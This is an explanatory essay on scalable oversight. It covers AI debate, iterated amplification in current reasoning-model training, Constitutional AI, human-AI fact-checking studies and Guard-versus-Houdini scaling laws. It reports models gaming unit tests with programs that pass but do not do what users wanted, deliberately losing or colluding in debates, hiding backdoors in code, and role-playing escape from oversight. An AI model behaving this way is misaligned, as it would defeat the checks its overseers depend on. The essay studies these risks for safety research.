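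*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, makes the general case for his side. It argues that a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones, and that we should expect building one with anything like current methods to end in human extinction. On this view, debate puts two such systems in front of a judge who can't follow the subject. The theorems cover only models that play to win the debate, not a model that would lose on purpose or cooperate with its opponent in pursuit of a goal outside the game. Yudkowsky also doubts the institutions that would have to choose the protocol and notice if it failed, possibly with only one attempt.

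Irving grants much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work for superintelligent models. He doubts that good behaviour reliably carries over to new tasks, partly because of a DeepMind chatbot he worked on. It avoided racism when answering factual questions, but after his team trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. He expects superintelligence within two or three years and thinks the time to slow down is already past.

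Irving hopes that developers don't have to hit a precise target. If models that are nearly good help to train their successors, the process may correct its own errors and settle into good behaviour, much as Christiano hopes corrigibility will. Irving also thinks that opposing models can keep one another in check. Robert Moses, the New York official, used to draft laws with obscure clauses that gave him power, and legislators noticed only after they had voted. Irving argues that an equally skilled opponent would have pointed out the clause. Once they were shown it, the legislators would not have needed Moses's skill to understand it. Developers can also monitor a model and intervene in its training far more closely than anyone could with a politician.

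The example works because the second Moses can find the harmful clause. An obfuscated argument is like a bill whose harmful clause even he can't find, and the new protocols handle this by rejecting bills that depend on every clause being harmless. That rule seems reasonable for a judge who can accept losing some good proposals. It is less useful to developers who are racing one another and may not want to wait for a sturdier argument.

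Irving accepts that if alignment requires a precise target, "we're not going to make it". So the two men disagree largely about how much error the process can tolerate, and nobody has measured that. Irving suggests starting with a small model, saving perhaps 1,000 versions of it during training, and mapping the points at which it could turn towards good or bad behaviour. The map might show developers where to take the most care, though he expects that behaviour could change abruptly once models become much more capable than people.

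## Amplification and distillation in current practice

Developers now train many models with a loop that looks like iterated amplification, but most of these loops don't include a person. In Christiano's loop, A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)), a person, H, works with the model, A, in every round. In the common version, A ← Distill(Amplify(A)), the model works on a problem for longer, or tries it many times, and trains on its own best attempts. This can make a model much more capable without passing on anyone's judgment.

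### How reasoning models fit

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. This is a form of amplification, because the model usually answers better than when it replies at once. Training then makes the successful chains of thought more likely. In the typical cycle that *SIRI* (2025) describes, the current model generates answers, a reward model labels them, and the developer trains a stronger model on the labelled answers. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the reward model.

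Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem 30% of the time. In ten attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer can find the successful attempts with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the right output. Training the model on those attempts raises its success rate. Without tests, the developer could train on the most common answer, but that works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, the most common of 100 answers will be wrong about 95% of the time.

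In this loop, the model also learns nothing from problems it never solves. *Dyna-Think* (2025) ran such a loop for five rounds on agents that operate a computer. In one version, when the agent failed a task, the researchers told it how they would check its work, let it try again, and removed the hint before training. Even with the hint, the agent solved only some of these tasks.

Ornith (2026) extended the loop so that the model also proposes new tasks and writes the scaffolding (the instructions and tools around the model) for each one. The 2018 experiments left open how to find the right questions to practise on, and this is one response. The largest Ornith-1.5 model scored 86.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents, compared with 85.0 for Claude Opus 4.8.

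A unit test, like the result of a game of Go, is an outside check that prevents the model from drifting towards answers that merely look right to an earlier version of itself. But the inductive argument for the safety of iterated amplification no longer applies. That argument requires an aligned overseer in every round, whereas a test accepts any program that passes it, including one that doesn't do what the user wanted. METR's results for o3 show that models do find such programs. Perfect training would no longer lead to HCH either, so any reasons for trusting HCH don't carry over, and developers who train this way need another reason to expect good behaviour.

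### Developers who name the method

In *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), the San Francisco company Deep Cogito announced five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, trained with "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". A small team built them from existing Llama and Qwen models in about 75 days. For amplification, the team used methods such as longer thinking, checking answers and sampling several responses. It then trained each model to reach the improved answers with less work. The 70-billion-parameter model beat Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size on most standard benchmarks. Deep Cogito used the method in all subjects, including those without checkable answers, but the company doesn't explain in the announcement how it identified better answers in those subjects.

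Four more models followed in July, with 70 to 671 billion parameters. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) argues that other reasoning models had improved mostly by searching for longer, and that a model should instead learn to guess where its own reasoning will lead. Training usually rewards only the final answer, but Deep Cogito also trained the reasoning itself in its largest model, to discourage wandering. This model matched DeepSeek R1 with chains of thought 60% shorter. The company put the total cost of its first eight models at under $3.5 million.

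The Decoder's *The best open weight LLM from a US company is a finetuned DeepSeek model* reports that the next version, Cogito v2.1, used an average of 4,894 tokens (pieces of text) per benchmark question, compared with 9,178 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successful distillation should produce shorter reasoning at a similar score. Outsiders can't study how Cogito's reasoning became shorter because, according to the European Open Source AI Index, Deep Cogito released the model's weights but not its fine-tuning data or training code.

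All these results concern capability. Deep Cogito calls the method an alignment strategy, but its announcements report no test of whether a model still accepts correction after several rounds, or still does what its users want. The company also promotes the method as "not upper bounded by overseer intelligence". Christiano, by contrast, wanted the overseer to become more capable along with the model and always stay ahead of it.

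*SAGE-32B* (2026) uses the term "Distillation and Amplification" even more loosely. Its model learned to use software tools from five million examples produced by a stronger model from DeepSeek. For every correct command, the developers added three faulty ones, such as a flight search with a date in the past. The model also trained on corrections of failed attempts. Training a weaker model on a stronger model's output is ordinary distillation, and nothing in that step enables the student's successors to surpass the teacher.

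### AI feedback from written principles

Human ratings are expensive, so developers also have a model rate answers according to written principles. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In its first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles, rewrites it, and is then trained on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and a reward model learns from these choices. In the original version, people still rated answers for helpfulness, but nobody labelled individual answers as harmful or harmless.

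This is predicted judgment with very little human labelling. The model estimates how people who hold the principles would judge an answer, relying mainly on what it has learned from human writing.

The first stage resembles amplification because criticising and rewriting an answer takes more work than writing it once. Training then teaches the model to give the better version straight away. But people contribute their judgment mainly through the list of principles. Suppose one principle forbids helping with crimes, and an apprentice locksmith asks how to open a lock without the key. If the model mistakes this for a burglar's question, it will repeat the mistake when it criticises, rewrites and compares answers, and there will be no human label to correct it. In iterated amplification, H answers a sample of the questions and could notice the mistake. Developers could add a similar check here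 by asking people to judge a random sample, as Christiano suggested for approval-directed agents.

The Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) predicts that people will still be needed even if AI systems do all the rating, because someone has to write the rules and test the AI raters. One alignment researcher at Anthropic wrote that the company still relied heavily on direct human review to catch alignment problems.

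### Early tests of people with AI help

To test whether AI help improves human judgment, researchers need tasks that are too hard for the people being helped but not for experts. In a "sandwiching" experiment, the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get good answers out of the model, and researchers check those answers against the experts'.

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports an early experiment of this kind. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering either specialist exam questions or questions about a 5,000-word story. They had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the assistant had the whole text. With its help, participants did better than either they or the assistant did alone.

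In one conversation, a participant asked the assistant to quote the passage behind its answer and saw that the passage supported a different answer. People in 2022 still read more carefully than the models, so each side could correct the other. Critics doubt that the result will carry over to models that are better than people at everything. In a later replication with the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right if their conversation went beyond one exchange. This suggests that some of them did well by answering the questions they knew and relying on the model for the rest.

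OpenAI also trained models to write critiques. In 2022, critiques of summaries helped people find flaws they would have missed. CriticGPT, from 2024, looked for mistakes in code. Jain and colleagues point out that it did better than individual people, but that a person working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### Fact-checking with human and AI ratings

Jain and colleagues tested assisted judgment on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. Their AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer and used the share of runs that gave it as its confidence. The human raters were members of the public not selected for fact-checking skill.

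| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| A majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI rater | 87.7% |
| The AI rater, or a majority of people when its confidence is 62% or less | 89.3% |
| The same, but the people also see the evidence the AI found | 91.3% |

The AI rater had low confidence on 280 sentences. It judged about 169 of them correctly, while a majority of people judged about 200 correctly, so leaving these sentences to people added about 30 correct judgments overall.

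The researchers compared nine kinds of assistance on these sentences. The only one that clearly helped was showing people search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict, which raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but people did worse on the rest than with no help. Showing people two opposing AI arguments, a very short form of debate, made no clear difference.

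When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, a single rater without help was right 82.7% of the time on average. The evidence no longer improved their judgments of the difficult sentences, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence, made those judgments worse.

### Two wider studies in 2026

Two later studies tried similar methods on many kinds of task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) used questions about science, long texts, facts and deception, with GPT-5-mini as the AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) used tasks closer to safety work, such as spotting lies or dangerous plans, with Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

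| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,886 | 3,957 |
| Participants | More than 420 | 416 |
| Majority or most common human answer | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% (Sonnet) |
| Perfect choice between the two | About 78% | 78.0% |
| Result of the methods tested | 69.3% at best | On average, 0.3 points below the better of the two |

People could have corrected many of the AI's mistakes, but the methods couldn't identify when to ask for their help. In Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Their 0.4-point gain was also far too small for a study of that size to establish.

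Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of help on questions where the AI had low confidence. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Nearly all of the reliable gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly.

The second kind of help is closer to amplification, but with the roles reversed. The model divided the question, answered the parts it was sure of, passed the rest to a person, and combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 10 to 25 points on three sets of questions, fell by 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, and didn't change on questions about deception. These figures are rough because the test covered only 122 questions across eight sets. But the reason for the failure on deception is clear. Given a conversation about gardening, the model divided up the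 gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

Shi and colleagues adapted both methods. In one version, people saw three candidate answers in random order, without the model's confidence. In the other, they worked through subtasks that the model had to connect to the overall goal. Overall human accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. But on questions that the model got wrong by itself, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidate answers, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks. In one set of unsafe plans, people recognised 89.7% without help, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with help.

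When Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people seldom picked the right one (11% of the time on a set of questions about lying). In one set about culture, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its work. The comparison is not entirely fair because the assistants couldn't search the web, while the models answering alone could on two of the sets.

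This result matters for amplification because the next model would train on the assisted answers. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, 63% of the unassisted human answers were also wrong, compared with 79% of the assisted ones. Assistance improved the labels on questions the model could already answer, but made them worse where the model most needed correcting. People still contributed something a second model would not, because the two models' mistakes overlapped more with each other than either model's did with people's.

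### Chains of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight fares as the gap in capability grows. They treat it as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Language models played both roles, and each model received a rating for each role, as chess players do. If the ratings are G and H,

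P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half its games, and one rated 400 points lower wins one in eleven. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbots.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Which role gained more from general ability | Estimated success against a system 400 points ahead |
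|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group through discussion | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but they were no better at hiding working faults.

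The estimates in the last column allow for a chain, in which each overseer checks a slightly stronger system that then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed. Suppose that oversight is easier than evasion, so that a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and that the final system is 1,000 points ahead of the first Guard. If both ratings rise point for point with general ability, the formula gives:

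| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 500 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 200 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 100 | 95% | 58% |

A chain helps a great deal here, up to a point, but if evasion is easier, it lowers the Guard's chance of success. For example, when the Guard has a 200-point disadvantage at equal ability, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts with one step and about once in 3,300 with two.

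Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if developers have to repeat the process. If oversight has a 10% chance of failing with each new generation of models, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance that developers still have control falls below half at the seventh generation.

These percentages are not forecasts for real systems. The Houdinis were following instructions to deceive, the games were simple, and the researchers tested only single steps, then calculated the results for chains. They treated the steps as independent, but a Guard that had been fooled once might pass the problem on. Researchers disagree about how large real gaps will be. Some expect the gaps between generations to grow, because the length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially. Others point out that ratings like those from Chatbot Arena have risen in roughly a straight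 line, which would keep the gaps about the same size.

### Whether anyone has tested the full method

Jain and colleagues wrote in 2025 that iterated amplification had not yet been evaluated on realistic tasks. The method must first break tasks into parts. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, noted that little safety research was exploring direct task decomposition as of early 2024, because breaking every problem into simple parts is very hard in practice.

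Several experiments have tested parts of the method:

| Experiment | A person judges with AI help | A model trains on the results | The loop repeats | Realistic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problems, 2018 | No, a program does | Yes | Yes | No |
| Book summaries, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Sandwiching, 2022 | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Fact-checking and the 2026 studies | Yes | No | No | Yes |
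| Deep Cogito's models, 2025 | None reported | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The book summaries come closest, and Xu and colleagues call them an early success on a realistic task. But the researchers did not repeatedly use a newly trained model to make the overseer stronger. The 2025 remark still appears to hold for the full method in December 2026, but it would be too strong as a claim about every part of it.

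A fuller test now looks feasible. Researchers could train a new AI rater on the verdicts of people who have seen the current rater's evidence, give the new rater to the same people, and repeat. They could use sentences with known answers to check whether mistakes shrink or spread. The results might still reveal little about much stronger systems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it a core difficulty to design tasks whose capability gaps resemble the unknown future gap between people and superhuman AI. In the fact-checking study, practice alone closed more than half of the gap between one person and the AI rater.
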